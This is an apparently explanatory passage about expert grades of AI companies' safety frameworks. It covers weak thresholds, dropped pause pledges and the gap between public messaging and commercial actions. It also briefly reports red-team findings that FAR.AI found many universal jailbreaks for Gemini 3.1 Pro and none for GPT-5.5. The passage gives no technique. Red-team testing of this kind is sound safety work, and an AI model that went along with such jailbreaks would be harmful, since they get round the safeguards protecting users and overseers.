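The experts concluded that companies were publishing fuller frameworks, but with "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who could stop a release. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their models came close to certain danger levels. The experts also saw a gap at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI between leaders' reassuring public messages and the companies' commercial and political actions.

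These grades are expert opinions, and the institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, so a more sympathetic panel might have given higher ones. The institute also stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, six days before Anthropic launched Fable 5.

A company's openness is a poor guide to how well a particular guardrail works. The Future of Life Institute gave its highest grades for information sharing to the three companies with the best overall grades. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both received a B-, but that summer FAR.AI found many universal jailbreaks for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.
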